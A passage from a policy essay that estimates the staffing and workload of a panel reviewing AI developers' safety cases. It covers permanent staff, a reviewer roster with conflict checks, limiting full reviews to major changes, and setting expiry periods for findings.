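A panel that reviewed safety cases would need at least a small permanent technical staff, perhaps four or five people. They would manage confidential files, track model versions and remember what earlier reviews had found. Like the UN Panel's drafting staff, they should answer to the panel on scientific matters, whichever UN body employs them. Their contracts should stop them from moving straight to a developer whose case they have reviewed.

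For the rest of the work, the panel could keep a roster of paid reviewers. This would help with sudden rushes and unusual subjects, but the roster would have to be large. If a third of 60 reviewers had ties to the developer or a competitor, and half of the others were busy, the panel would have 20 people to choose from, or four in each of five specialisms. It should therefore check the most common conflicts in advance, so that it does not spend the first week of a review looking for people.

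The panel could limit full reviews to major changes, such as a new base model, access to new tools, weaker safeguards or a big rise in a dangerous ability. If only four of the 12 cases needed the full four weeks and the same team spent one week on each of the other eight, the total would fall from 288 person-weeks to 144. Developers would have a reason to describe major changes as minor, so the panel could require them to report every change and then examine a random sample of the supposedly minor ones more closely.

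Letting findings expire would add some work back. If each of the 12 findings lasted six months and a renewal took six people a week, renewing them all once would take 72 person-weeks, or about 1.6 posts. A three-month limit would require three rounds of renewals to cover a year, or almost five posts. Developers would replace some models before renewal, so the real figures would probably be lower. Six months seems a sensible initial limit, provided that a finding also lapses as soon as the developer makes a major change.
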